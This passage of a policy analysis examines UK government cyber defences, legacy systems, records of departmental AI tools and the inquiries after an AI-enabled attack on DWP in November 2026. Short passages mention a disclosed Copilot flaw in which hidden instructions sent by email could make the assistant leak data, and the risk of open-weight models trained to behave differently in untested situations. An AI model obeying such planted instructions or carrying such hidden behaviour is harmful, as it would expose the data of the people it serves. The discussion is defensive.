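- **Response planning**, or deciding in advance what to do about one.

Officials told ministers that the risk to government was "extremely high". The published findings describe departments as a group, so they do not show how DWP scored. In November 2026 DWP noticed suspicious activity and had a plan to follow, which suggests it was not among the worst departments at monitoring or planning. Its monitoring may still have been poor if the attackers had been inside its systems for weeks by then.

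GovAssure also left out legacy systems, meaning old software or hardware still in use that is hard to update, support or secure. The officials in charge thought many of the scheme's recommended protections could not be applied to these systems. This was a sensible reason, but it meant the best evidence about government's defences excluded the systems most likely to be weak.

Departments reported on legacy systems separately and in less detail. By March 2024 they had counted at least 228 of these systems and rated 63 red, because serious problems were likely and would be damaging. They had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228.

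Government departments were short of both money and staff for cyber security. In 2021 the government gave them £1.3 billion for cyber security and legacy systems, but from January 2023 some departments cut their security programmes significantly to pay for other priorities. In 2023-24, one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker. Several departments had vacancies in more than half of their cyber posts, and 70% of the specialists who design secure systems were temporary. Departments blamed civil service pay and slow recruitment.

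### What officials told MPs in 2025

The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines public spending, questioned four senior officials about the audit on 10 March 2025. Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, told the committee that people should be "extremely worried". Hostile states and criminals had improved faster than the government expected. Bella Powell, the cyber director, accepted that departments' defences were not good enough for the threat. Cat Little, who ran the Cabinet Office, thought there would always be a gap between the two.

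Officials do not often criticise their own defences this bluntly in public, which makes the evidence more convincing. But they had a reason to sound worried, because the government was deciding departments' budgets at the time.

Devine added that officials used to worry mainly about stolen information and now also feared the disruption of essential services.

The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked what the head of a department should do if its systems started behaving oddly. Powell answered that the department's security team would contact the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, directly or through the NCSC. DWP named both bodies as partners in its first notice about the attack, so this reporting process seems to have worked as Powell described.

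*Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn* (Dunton, 2025) gives the main findings of the report the committee published that May. By January 2025, 28 public bodies had identified 319 legacy systems and rated about a quarter of them red. The increase from 228 systems may only mean that organisations had looked harder, because nobody in central government knew the total. When DSIT reviewed the state of digital government, 15% of the organisations it spoke to could not describe their own legacy technology. The committee called the lack of central knowledge "unacceptable", and Clifton-Brown said the independent checks had confirmed "our battlements are crumbling".

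The Cabinet Office also told the committee that it believed adversaries were already using AI to test the government's defences. If it was right, an attacker using AI against DWP 18 months later was doing what officials had expected.

### The Government Cyber Action Plan

In January 2026 the government gave up the main target of its 2022 strategy, which was to make every government organisation resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. In DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), ministers accepted that this was "not achievable" by then and described the risk to the public sector as "critically high".

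They blamed a long period of underinvestment and confusion over who was responsible for what. The plan tries to deal with the confusion by naming people:

- The most senior official in each department is personally accountable for its cyber risk. At DWP this was Sir Peter Schofield when the plan came out.
- That official must appoint a board member who understands cyber security, and senior people to run security and technology.
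- The most senior official at DSIT owns the risks that are too large for one department, such as an attack by a hostile state or a flaw in software that many departments use.
- A new group, which the DSIT official chairs, can challenge departments that manage their risks badly and refer problems upwards.

The plan's £210 million went to the new Government Cyber Unit to provide departments with direction, advice and shared services. Departments still had to find the money to replace their own old systems, which the minister responsible, Ian Murray, told them to do urgently. The £210 million is about a sixth of what departments received in 2021 for security and legacy systems together.

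Departments also had money for cyber security and legacy systems from the 2025 Spending Review. This time, the Treasury and the Government Digital Service were monitoring how departments used it to stop them spending it on something else, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). The monitoring was a direct response to the auditors' findings.

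The attack came during the plan's first phase, which runs until April 2027 and is mostly for setting up the unit, its rules and its services. Departments are not due to be carrying out fully costed improvements until April 2029, so it would be unfair to treat the attack as proof that the plan had failed. But if the attackers used a weakness that the plan was meant to remove, the attack does show the harm of starting so late.

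### An out-of-date list of old systems

In February 2026, nine months before the attack, DSIT still could not say with confidence which legacy systems mattered most. That month its most senior official, Emran Mian, sent the Public Accounts Committee a list of them. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of his covering letter, reports that the list's scores dated from 2024 and that nobody had updated them during 2025. Some organisations had not replied, and DSIT had never asked others.

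Each system received a mark from one to six on each of seven questions, such as whether it had known security flaws and whether anyone still knew how to maintain it. The marks measured how outdated a system was, not how much damage its failure would do, so a neglected staff directory could score worse than a system that pays pensions.

Mian asked the committee to keep the list secret because legacy systems are often harder to secure and publicity might attract attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the names of individual systems, but the secrecy also means nobody outside government can check whether DWP's systems were on the list or how they scored.

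In May, DSIT said it could not turn the 2024 data into a list of priorities for the whole of government, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Beyond the Vote's page on the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) records that work on measuring the cost of legacy technology had slipped from January to the autumn. The Public Accounts Committee had already complained in *Government services* of "a lack of clear urgency" about old systems and poor data.

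### How DWP rated its own risk

Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee on 29 October 2025 that DWP's annual report listed cyber risk among its most significant risks. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions Overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that DWP had eight main risk themes in 2024-25 and rated four of them "high" at the end of March 2025. Judging by Schofield's description, cyber risk was probably one of the four. DWP may have changed the rating by the time of its latest annual report, which covers 2025-26 and on which the National Audit Office reported in July 2026.

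Organisations usually rate a risk by combining its likelihood with the harm it would do, so a "high" rating would not necessarily mean that DWP's defences were bad. DWP holds the bank details, and often the medical information, of millions of people. A successful attack would do enormous harm, so the risk could be rated high even if such an attack were unlikely. Wylie, the department's head of digital services, named loss of data and disruption to services as the two outcomes it was trying to prevent.

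### DWP's old technology

Helen Wylie gave MPs the most useful figures at the same hearing. DWP had 488 applications, and about 56% of them, or roughly 273, had some "tech debt". This is the work that builds up when an organisation puts off updating or replacing its software. It ranges from a minor part that needs an update to a program that nobody alive knows how to change, so the 273 are not all legacy systems in the stricter sense. The figures for old technology in government are easy to mix up:

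| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| At least 228 | Legacy systems that departments reported to the centre | March 2024 |
| 319 | Legacy systems that 28 public bodies had identified | January 2025 |
| About 56% of 488 | DWP applications with some tech debt | October 2025 |
| 28% | Estimated share of all government technology that is legacy | January 2026 |

DWP was using money from the previous spending review to deal with its 36 most critical cases in 2025-26. It then planned to spend three years on the rest, instead of the five it originally expected. It gives every system a risk score and tries to reduce the combined total, which Wylie expected to be 58% lower by the end of 2028-29.

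This doesn't mean that an attack would be 58% less likely, because the scores also cover things like whether a supplier is still in business and whether DWP can hire people who know the software. Also, an attacker may need only one way in. If ten systems score 10 points each and the department replaces six, the total falls by 60%, but the attacker still has four systems to try.

DWP planned to start with the large systems that affect the most people and leave some very specialised ones, such as the system for sharing a pension after a divorce, until last. This order makes sense for claimants, but whether it makes sense for security depends on how well DWP can separate the specialised systems from the rest of its network, because an intruder may use one of them to reach a more important system.

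Clifton-Brown's committee welcomed the plans in its *DWP follow-up* (2026), published on 9 January. But it thought carrying them out in three years would be "highly challenging", The Independent reported. Clifton-Brown promised to keep watching DWP's "reliance on out-of-date technology" in a press release reproduced in WiredGov's *People risk being pushed into poverty by DWP’s continuing unacceptably poor service*. The department was about eight months into the three years when the attack came.

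### Could other defences make up for old systems?

Wylie told the committee that tech debt did not in itself worsen DWP's security, because the department had put layers of protection around its systems. Schofield made the same argument. For example, an old system might sit on a separate part of the network, protected by a login check and software that monitors traffic. An attacker would have to get past all of these before the system's age mattered.

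The principle is sound, and Powell had recommended it to the same committee in March. If three layers worked independently and each stopped 80% of attackers, fewer than one attacker in 100 would get through all three. In practice, layers often fail together. A stolen administrator's password might open all of them, and an understaffed monitoring team will miss things at every layer.

Wylie's claim was still too strong. Three months later, DSIT wrote that legacy systems "often cannot be defended by modern cyber security measures", and Mian described them as an easier target. Both were writing about government in general, and DWP may have protected its old systems better than most. But even good layers of protection only reduce the extra risk from an old system. If they removed it, there would be little reason to consider known security flaws when deciding which systems to replace.

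The officials were more convincing about how DWP would respond to an attack. Executives practised by talking through imagined emergencies in tabletop exercises. Wylie said that the department kept its emergency plans outside its own computer systems, so staff could read them if everything went offline, and that it would prioritise payments over less urgent work such as giving advice. The November 2026 attack tested some of these plans. DWP quickly closed its websites and kept paying people, much as Wylie had described 13 months earlier.

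DWP had also dealt with some of the problems the auditors found elsewhere. Wylie sat on its executive team and led a group of about 8,000 people. The department's lead non-executive director had overhauled the digital systems of Lloyds Bank. Its team of security specialists had grown, and DWP hosted the Government Security Academy, which retrains civil servants from other backgrounds in cyber skills.

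An independent verdict on DWP's defences is missing. The department measured itself against the American NIST security standard, put its most critical systems through GovAssure and brought in outside assessors, who were due to report in December 2025. A published summary of their findings would have been better evidence than the department's own assurances. MPs had a chance to ask on 21 January 2026, when Schofield and the finance director, Catherine Vaughan, appeared before the Work and Pensions Committee. Schofield had told the other committee that DWP's finance chief oversaw security. None of the session's 72 questions was about cyber risk or legacy systems, and cyber security came up only when Vaughan mentioned the academy in an answer about apprenticeships.

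### Do old weaknesses matter more than AI?

One response to Burnham's statement is that the government emphasised the wrong thing. AI agents were mostly exploiting weaknesses defenders already knew about, as the NCSC had warned days before the attack. The government had known for years that its departments had many such weaknesses. Fixing them would help against any attacker, with or without AI, and was within the government's control, unlike the spread of AI tools.

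Earlier attacks support this argument. Criminals broke into the British Library in October 2023, before AI agents could do much hacking. Powell told MPs that the attackers had published about 500,000 records and encrypted most of the library's servers, and that the recovery had cost £6 million to £7 million, more than 40% of the library's reserves. The library said that old technology had made the damage worse. An attack on Synnovis, which tests blood for the NHS, disrupted more than 10,000 appointments in 2024.

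The counterargument is that AI makes existing weaknesses more expensive to leave alone. Devine told MPs that AI would not create new threats but would "exacerbate the threats that are already out there", for example by helping attackers probe for gaps. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack through a flaw in an old system would cost £40 million. If the chance of such an attack is 2% a year, the flaw costs an average of £800,000 a year, and a department might reasonably decide not to spend £2 million a year on replacing the system. If cheap AI agents raise the chance to 10%, the same flaw costs an average of £4 million a year, and replacing the system is worth the money.

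The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. The first is right about what departments should fix, and the second gives a reason to fix it sooner. They differ more over blame. If the attackers got in through a flaw that DWP had known about for years, the department and the ministers who set its budget would bear much of the responsibility, however sophisticated the attackers' software was. If AI had found a flaw that nobody knew about, the department and ministers would have a better excuse.

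Departments were already short of money and skilled staff, and telling them that AI has made better defences urgent does not give them either. DWP had already shortened its programme from five years to three, and going much faster would have left less time to test the changes.

As Martin noted, Burnham did not describe what the DWP attack involved, so it is unclear whether either argument explains it. The attackers could have used an unpatched old application, a stolen staff password, a supplier's connection or a new flaw in modern software. They may also have tried many things and failed. Replacing old applications would have helped with the first of these but done little about a stolen password.

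The list of services that went offline does not help to identify the weakness either, because DWP closed nearly everything as a precaution. The list included Universal Credit and the State Pension, which Wylie had named among the services where DWP had already invested in better technology.

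## What does the government record about the AI models it uses, and did the gap matter here?

The government has no central record of the AI models its departments use. Departments publish records of some AI tools, including several at DWP, but the rules don't cover most of the AI that civil servants use internally. A complete list would help if a model or supplier turned out to be unsafe, but it would not stop outsiders from using their own AI to attack a department, which is the most natural reading of Burnham's statement.

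### The answer to Ben Spencer

On 18 November 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked about the AI models in use across government departments (question 44419). The minister Stephanie Peacock replied that there was "no central tracking" of them. She answered before the attack, so her reply was not about it. The Citizens, a British campaign group, linked her reply to the attack in its newsletter on 2 December.

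Spencer was also questioning departments one at a time. On 26 November, probably the day DWP detected the intruders, Lilian Greenwood told him in an answer on the UK Parliament website that DWP "does not use open-weight AI models published by developers based in China". Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

The Foreign Office gave a narrower answer on 2 December, in UK Parliament's *China* (2026). The minister Uma Kumaran said that the department did not make Chinese open-weight generative models available to staff "on our cloud platforms". Her answer does not cover models that do something other than generate text, models on the department's own machines, or models inside products it has bought. Nothing suggests that the Foreign Office uses any of these. But if every department answers a slightly different question, nobody can combine the answers to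 describe what the government as a whole uses.

An open-weight model does not normally send data back to its developer, because it runs on the user's own systems. The greater worry about Chinese models is that a developer could train one to behave differently in situations that a department's tests might never cover. A developer in any country could do this, though British officials have more reason to suspect some governments than others.

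Spencer implies in the questions that the centre of government can't judge this risk if it doesn't know which models departments have. The government's defence is that departments do the checking. Officials and ministers may only use generative AI tools that their own department has approved, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, and they need specific approval to use consumer versions for official work.

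DWP made a similar defence on 2 November. Spencer had asked what discussions it had held with the Government Digital Service, the Government Cyber Unit and the NCSC about buying AI. Greenwood replied, in an answer published by UK Parliament, that suppliers had to provide evidence about their AI and its security, and that DWP kept checking them throughout the contract. The answer did not say whether DWP had held discussions with any of the three bodies.

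Leaving approval to departments makes sense because DWP knows far better than the Cabinet Office what a tool will do with a claimant's letter. It works less well when something changes after approval. If a supplier is hacked, central government will not know which departments to warn, even if each of them did its checks properly.

Some departments also don't know the full extent of their own AI use. The Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves staff to verify the output, according to Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. The ministry could still have a good list of approved tools without tracking when staff use them.

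### How the published records work

The government's nearest equivalent to a register is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that public bodies use to describe certain algorithmic tools. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the government kept or planned a register of AI systems, and the minister Ian Murray pointed to ATRS (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). His answer is consistent with what Peacock said, because ATRS covers only part of the AI that departments use and its records are organised by tool rather than by model.

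The rules are in the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). A public body has to work through roughly these questions:

1. Does the requirement apply to us? It applies to every ministerial and non-ministerial department, and to other central government bodies that run frontline services or regularly deal with the public. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act are exempt.
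2. Are we using the tool yet? A pilot counts, but a prototype does not.
3. Does the tool have a significant influence on decisions that affect the public, or deal with the public directly? If it does neither, no record is necessary.
4. Would we have to hide anything if someone asked for the record under freedom of information law? If so, the body can leave that part out or describe it more vaguely. In rare cases it can keep the whole tool secret.

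The third question excludes many tools. A chatbot that advises benefit claimants needs a record, but a similar one that helps staff with their computers does not, and neither does Microsoft Copilot when civil servants use it to summarise meetings. These exclusions are reasonable for a scheme meant to tell people how algorithms affect them. But they make the records much less useful for security, because an assistant that can read staff emails and files may be a more attractive target than a tool that sorts letters.

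Under the exemptions, a department can withhold details that would harm national security, reveal commercial secrets or help people cheat a tool, but the policy warns against citing commercial secrecy too freely. Companies that want to sell algorithms for decisions about the public should be comfortable with some openness.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* divides a record into two tiers. The first is a short description for general readers. The second is much longer and covers who is responsible for the tool, which companies helped build it, how staff use its results, what model and data it uses, and what could go wrong.

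The duty to publish is a government policy that ministers announced in February 2024. No statute requires it. The main pressure on departments comes through spending approvals. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department that wants approval for certain high-risk or important digital spending must explain how it is meeting the duty. Answering that it is not "will not lead to an automatic rejection", but the department must give a reason.

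Freedom of information law can be stronger. When someone asked DWP about AI tools it intended to include in ATRS, DWP refused, citing an exemption for information it already planned to publish. On 24 September 2025, the Information Commissioner ruled that DWP could not rely on that exemption (ICO, *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2025).

DWP published a record of one tool about five weeks later and a record of a second tool four weeks after that. The ruling may have led DWP to publish sooner, or the records may have been nearly ready, as DWP implied in its original excuse.

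### How many tools have records?

Public bodies had published 157 ATRS records by 23 November 2026. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives the total for May 2025 as 59, so public bodies had added just over five a month since then.

The total is hard to judge without knowing how many tools should have records. A department with three records might have three tools that qualify, or 30. Each organisation was supposed to identify its own qualifying tools, so the government could compare that number with the number of records published.

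The 157 also include tools from outside central government. In June 2026 the search page for the *Algorithmic transparency records* listed 37 organisations. About 15 of these were councils, police forces, Welsh bodies and other local organisations, which the requirement does not cover. The list included all of the 17 departments in the first phase except the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which may not have had a tool that qualified.

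DWP was slow to start publishing records of the AI it uses. In 2025, Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* reported that the department had published one record, although it was using between nine and 12 AI technologies. Novara, a left-wing news site, based its count on DWP's accounts, documents released under freedom of information law and a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Some of those technologies may not have needed a record, but more than one probably did.

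The department has since published more. The Public Law Project still wrote in evidence to the Public Accounts Committee that DWP "has rarely been proactive" in publishing information about the machine learning it uses against fraud, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

### One DWP record: the letter scanner

DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, published in November 2025, is one of the department's more informative records. "Whitemail" is post that isn't on a standard DWP form, such as a handwritten letter. About 25,000 of these documents arrive a day, and a few are from people in serious trouble. The system handles each one like this:

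1. It converts the scanned page, including handwriting, into text.
2. It removes personal details such as the sender's name.
3. An AI model looks for signs that the writer may be vulnerable, for example because of domestic abuse or thoughts of suicide.
4. If it finds any, the system adds the document's reference number to a daily list. Staff look up the original letter and decide whether to do anything.
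5. If it finds none, the system labels the letter with one of nine subjects, such as a change of address, to help staff send it to the right team.

The model is BART, which Facebook's AI researchers released for anyone to download. It has about 406 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the models behind modern chatbots. DWP uses a version that can judge whether one sentence follows from another. In effect, the system gives the model a letter and a statement such as "this letter is about a change of address", and the model estimates how likely the statement is to be true. The system can then repeat this for the other subjects.

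The record is quite good for someone checking security. DWP names the supplier, Accenture, and says the system runs on Amazon's cloud service with no connection to or from the internet. The department's own security team reviewed the system and found no vulnerabilities. But under "model version" DWP wrote "N/A", which would be a problem if a flaw affected one version of BART and not another.

The record is weaker on how well the scanner works. DWP tested it on at least 15 invented documents for each subject, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. It reported "stable performance" but gave no figure for how many vulnerable people the scanner misses. Staff checked the results by hand every day after the launch, so the department probably knows much more about this than it has published.

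### DWP's other recorded tools

DWP has published records for at least three more tools. *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that reads messages in Universal Credit journals and flags any that suggest a risk of harm. *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* describes one that matches the health conditions people type into a claim form with those on the department's official list. *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes one that assesses the risk of fraud when someone asks for money before their first payment.

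| Tool | What it reads | What it produces | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scanner | Letters from the public | A list for staff to check, and subject labels | BART |
| Urgent messages | About 2 million journal messages a month | A red flag for the case manager | A simple statistical model |
| Medical matching | Health conditions on an online form | The closest condition on DWP's list | all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model |
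| Advances | Requests for an advance | An assessment of fraud risk | A machine learning classifier |

ATRS defines an algorithm broadly enough to include the urgent messages tool, which searches for particular words and phrases, gives each a weight, adds up the weights and flags the message if the total is high enough. In 2024 it caught about 80% of urgent messages, but only 15% of the messages it flagged were urgent. That balance is sensible if a case manager can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds and a missed message might be from someone in danger.

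Medical matching is a better example of AI replacing an older method. DWP used to compare words by their spelling, which matched "chronic fatigue" to "chronic renal failure" and got 35% of conditions right. The language model compares meanings and got 87% right in a test on 360 real entries.

These records would be awkward to use as a security list. The search page has filters for the organisation, the region and the stage a tool has reached, but none for its model or supplier. DWP calls the same supplier "Accenture (UK) Limited" in one record and "Accenture" in another. Both records give the same company number, but someone searching 157 records for every tool that depends on one firm could easily miss a few.

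### The planned central view

The Cabinet Office plans to create a central view of the AI that departments use. GovAI, the government's unit for its own use of AI, is separate from the research organisation of the same name. In July, the government launched a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance to put AI at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

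These plans follow a reorganisation. In *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, Saran (2026) reported in July on the disbanding of DSIT, which had been responsible for ATRS. The change could help if one team ends up with both the records and the power to ask for better ones. It could also cause delays while staff work out who does what.

A "central view" could be as simple as a count of the departments that use chatbots, which would help with planning but not in an emergency. To help with security, it would need to include each model and its version, the supplier, where the model runs, which data and systems it can reach, and whom to phone about it. DWP has already published much of this for the letter scanner. It would be harder to collect for internal assistants and for AI inside ordinary software, which departments may not think of as AI.

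Someone would also have to keep the record up to date. The government's list of legacy systems was out of date by the time MPs received it, even though old systems change slowly. A supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing the product's name, so departments would probably need contracts that oblige suppliers to tell them about such changes.

### The American inventory

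The US government's inventory of its AI uses covers many internal uses that ATRS would leave out. An executive order in December 2020 required federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and Congress made the inventory a legal requirement in 2022. The 2024 edition listed more than 1,700 uses, of which agencies identified 227 as affecting people's rights or safety.

Only about 13% of the American entries were in the category that most resembles the tools ATRS is meant to record, which suggests how much a scheme like ATRS might miss. The comparison is loose, because the definitions differ and the US government is much bigger, but the British records could be accurate and still cover only a small part of the AI in use.

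The American list was unreliable even though the law required it. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it reviewed. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It lists uses of AI, so an official trying to find every copy of a particular model might still have to ask the agencies directly.

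Britain could copy the wide scope without publishing the full list. The public needs to know about a tool that affects benefit decisions, but a full list of the models, versions and connections inside every department would help attackers. The government could keep a detailed list for its security staff and go on publishing ATRS records for everyone else. Outsiders would have to trust that the private list was complete, though auditors could check it.

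### Would a central list have made a difference at DWP?

The gap in the government's records probably did not matter here, based on what the government has made public. When ministers called the attack AI-enabled, they meant that the attackers used AI tools. An attacker can download a model or pay for access to one, and it will not appear on any list of the government's own AI. Peacock's answer was about the AI the government uses, not the tools Burnham was describing.

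The gap would matter more if the attackers had got in through one of DWP's AI tools. Nobody has published any evidence that they did, and how they got in is still unknown. The tools in the four records look like unlikely entry points. They sort, match or score what people send, and none of the records describes a tool that can send emails or change other systems by itself. The urgent messages model can't follow instructions, so a message written to trick it might be wrongly flagged as urgent but could not make it reveal data. There could still be a flaw in the software around these models, as there could be in any other part of the website.

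An AI assistant with access to staff emails and documents would be a more plausible target. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker steal information by emailing someone hidden instructions, even if the victim didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. ATRS does not require records for this kind of internal assistant, so it isn't possible to rule out every AI tool at DWP from the public records.

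But DWP needs an accurate list of its own models, rather than a central list, to investigate its own systems. It told Spencer flatly that it had no Chinese open-weight models, which suggests that it has such a list or at least knew whom to ask. A central list becomes useful when the problem could affect other departments too.

Suppose investigators found a flaw in a product that 12 of 20 departments use. With a good list, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre could ring those 12 the same morning, rather than asking all 20 and waiting for the slowest. DWP and the Foreign Office each took eight days to answer Spencer's parliamentary questions. Those go through officials and a minister, so an urgent call from security staff would be much quicker, but the NCSC now wants departments to fix some flaws within hours.

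An incomplete list could also do harm. If it included only nine of the 12 departments, the other three might assume they were safe because nobody had called them. The sensible approach would be to call the listed departments first and then ask all the others.

This was a good reason to build the list even before the attack. Spencer was right that the centre of government should know which models departments rely on. The government can fairly reply that the list would not have kept the attackers out, unless evidence emerges that they used a model or supplier it should have known about. The list would also compete for money with replacing old systems and hiring security staff, which would help against a much wider range of attacks.

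The clearest known connection between the attack and DWP's own AI is that the outage left the urgent messages tool with nothing to flag, because claimants could not send journal messages while Universal Credit was offline. At the usual rate of 2 million a month, they would have sent roughly 330,000 in the five days from 27 November to 1 December. Some of those would have been from people at risk of harm, who had to phone or go to a jobcentre instead.

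## What did the government order after the attack, and how did Parliament respond?

On 30 November ministers announced probably three inquiries, although reports can be read as describing four. Ministers set no public deadlines and did not promise to publish the findings. The government also said it would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but only to commit itself to reviewing whether the Bill's rules should cover its own services.

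### How many inquiries are there?

Downing Street and McFadden each listed the government's measures on the same day. Downing Street listed an urgent investigation into the cause of the attack, an expert-led review that DWP would take forward, and a rapid review of all departments' cyber defences. The Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, would commission the rapid review. McFadden's list, which KBY Technologies summarises from The Register, included an examination by the government's chief information security officer that Downing Street had not mentioned. The table shows how the two lists most likely fit together.

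| Inquiry | Who leads it | Downing Street's description | McFadden's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the attack | Probably the government's chief information security officer | The cause of the incident | The attack and how DWP handled it |
| Expert-led review | Experts the government has not named, through DWP | Lessons for the rest of government | The resilience of DWP's digital infrastructure |
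| Cross-government review | Someone the Cabinet Secretary chooses | All departments' cyber defences | How to speed up cyber defence across Whitehall |

The review that both lists call "expert-led" is probably the same one, since the government is unlikely to have ordered two reviews of all of Whitehall on one afternoon. The investigation of the attack is harder to match between the lists. Downing Street may have meant the technical work that DWP had been doing with the NCSC since the first night, in which case the chief information security officer's examination would be a separate, fourth exercise. Martin found it unclear how the urgent investigation differed from what the government normally does after a cyber incident.

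Whether these are one exercise or two affects what they can establish. Technical investigators work out how the attackers got in and what they reached. Judging how DWP handled the attack also requires asking whether staff missed a warning or ignored advice, and people may be less open about their mistakes if the same official leads both the technical investigation and the review of DWP's handling. The chief information security officer is independent of DWP but works for the central government that sets departments' security rules, and so may be less inclined to conclude that the rules were at fault.

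DWP also has a role in the review of its own infrastructure, and the government has not said who will choose the experts. Outside assessors were due to report on the department's defences in December 2025, so the experts could check what those assessors recommended and how much of it DWP had done by November 2026.

The cross-government review has the widest scope and, because it is meant to be rapid, probably the least time. It can't repeat the detailed GovAssure checks for every department, and could instead rely on departments' own descriptions of their security, the less reliable method that GovAssure replaced.

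A narrower review might be more useful. It could, for example, check which old systems in each department are reachable from the internet. Specialists can partly test this from outside. The review could also settle who is responsible for cyber risks too large for one department. The January action plan gave that responsibility to the most senior official at DSIT, which the government has since disbanded.

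### What the Bill covers

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. When an MP asked about protecting national infrastructure that December, Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, cited the bill (Westminster Brief, *National Infrastructure*, 2025). The bill had not become law a year later, when Downing Street said the government "will pass" it.

The Bill strengthens the 2018 rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It extends them to data centres and to managed IT providers, which run other organisations' computer systems. The existing rules cover some public bodies, such as NHS trusts, but not central government departments such as DWP.

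The main duties of organisations that the Bill covers are to take suitable steps to manage the risks to their systems and to report serious attacks. As introduced, the Bill requires a first report to the regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. The maximum fine for most serious breaches is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

The government kept adding to the Bill during 2026. In August it was considering a ban on buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). By September it had proposed amendments that would let ministers restrict such suppliers in critical infrastructure (Townsend, 2026, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*).

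An amendment of 19 October is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry. Six weeks before Burnham spoke about DWP, the government was therefore already seeking better information about attacks like the one he described, though from organisations that did not include DWP.

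### What the new amendment would do

KBY Technologies wrote that if the amendment passed, departments "could face the same incident-reporting duties" as the organisations the Bill covers. They could eventually, but not because of the amendment alone. Downing Street's wording is that it "will commit to a review of whether government services should be covered". Several things would have to happen before DWP had any new duties:

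1. Parliament accepts the amendment and passes the Bill.
2. The government carries out the review.
3. The review recommends covering government services, and ministers agree.
4. Ministers extend the rules to departments, through regulations or another Bill, and choose a regulator.

Departments would then need time to prepare, so the change would probably come too late to affect any attack in the next year or so.

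The Bill might not change the rules much, but it would change enforcement. When ministers published the Government Cyber Action Plan in January, they told Parliament in a DSIT statement that they would hold government to requirements equivalent to the Bill's. At present, if a department falls short, central officials can challenge it and refer the problem upwards. Under the Bill, a regulator could demand information, inspect the department and penalise it.

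The 24-hour deadline would probably have made no difference in November, because DWP was already working with the NCSC on the first morning. Reports under the Bill also go to officials and regulators, so MPs and claimants would not necessarily have learned more.

Inspection could have made more difference, because it happens before an attack. Some organisations never replied when DSIT asked about their old systems. A regulator with legal powers could require them to answer.

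Fines are the weakest part of the argument for covering departments. A fine on DWP would move public money from one part of government to another, and could leave less for fixing the problem that caused it. Partly for this reason, the Information Commissioner has mostly reprimanded public bodies since 2022 and fined them only in the worst cases. The fines are also small compared with the money DWP handles. It pays out £17 million in benefits about every half an hour, although a fine would presumably come from its much smaller running budget.

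Giving a regulator power to inspect departments and publish its main conclusions, with few or no fines, would deal with most of the problem at a modest cost. The reasonable case against covering departments at all is that ministers can already instruct them more easily than they can a private water company, and that compliance would take up the time of scarce security staff. But ministers have had that power for years, and in January they still had to abandon their 2030 target for government security.

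### How much should the government disclose?

McFadden declined to promise the Commons full disclosure of the attack's scope, origin and cost and the number of people affected. He said too much detail could help future attackers. He did not rule out publishing this information later, so the dispute is about whether the government should commit to doing so in advance.

His reason applies much better to some of the four than to others:

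- **Scope.** A list of the systems the attackers reached could show others where to look, at least until DWP has repaired them. A general description, such as whether they got beyond the public website, would give away much less.
- **Origin.** Naming a suspect too early could damage a prosecution or accuse the wrong country, so a delay here is reasonable.
- **Cost.** It is hard to see how this would help an attacker, except perhaps a criminal gang working out how much a victim might pay.
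- **Number of people affected.** Attackers usually know what they took. The figure might tell them how much of the theft investigators had noticed, but that is a small risk compared with leaving people unaware that criminals have their details.

DWP had not estimated the cost of the attack by 3 December. The Register reported that DWP had moved 1,400 people to answer phones, while other reports said 600. Both numbers could be right if more staff joined after the first day. If each person's time costs £150 a day, which is a guess, moving 1,400 people would divert roughly £210,000 of staff time from other work each day. Consultants and repairs could cost far more, and DWP may not know those costs for months.

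Officials have good reasons to wait before saying how many people an attack has affected. After a cyberattack in September 2024, Transport for London said that about 5,000 customers faced a higher risk. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, the BBC later revealed that the attackers had compromised the personal information of around 10 million people. The smaller figure covered only the people at greatest risk, but many customers would have taken it to mean that their own details were safe.

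Transport for London emailed more than 7 million people about the breach. Up to 3 million others may never have received a message, and journalists made the full scale public. The case supports McFadden's caution about early numbers and shows the value of a commitment to publish a fuller number later.

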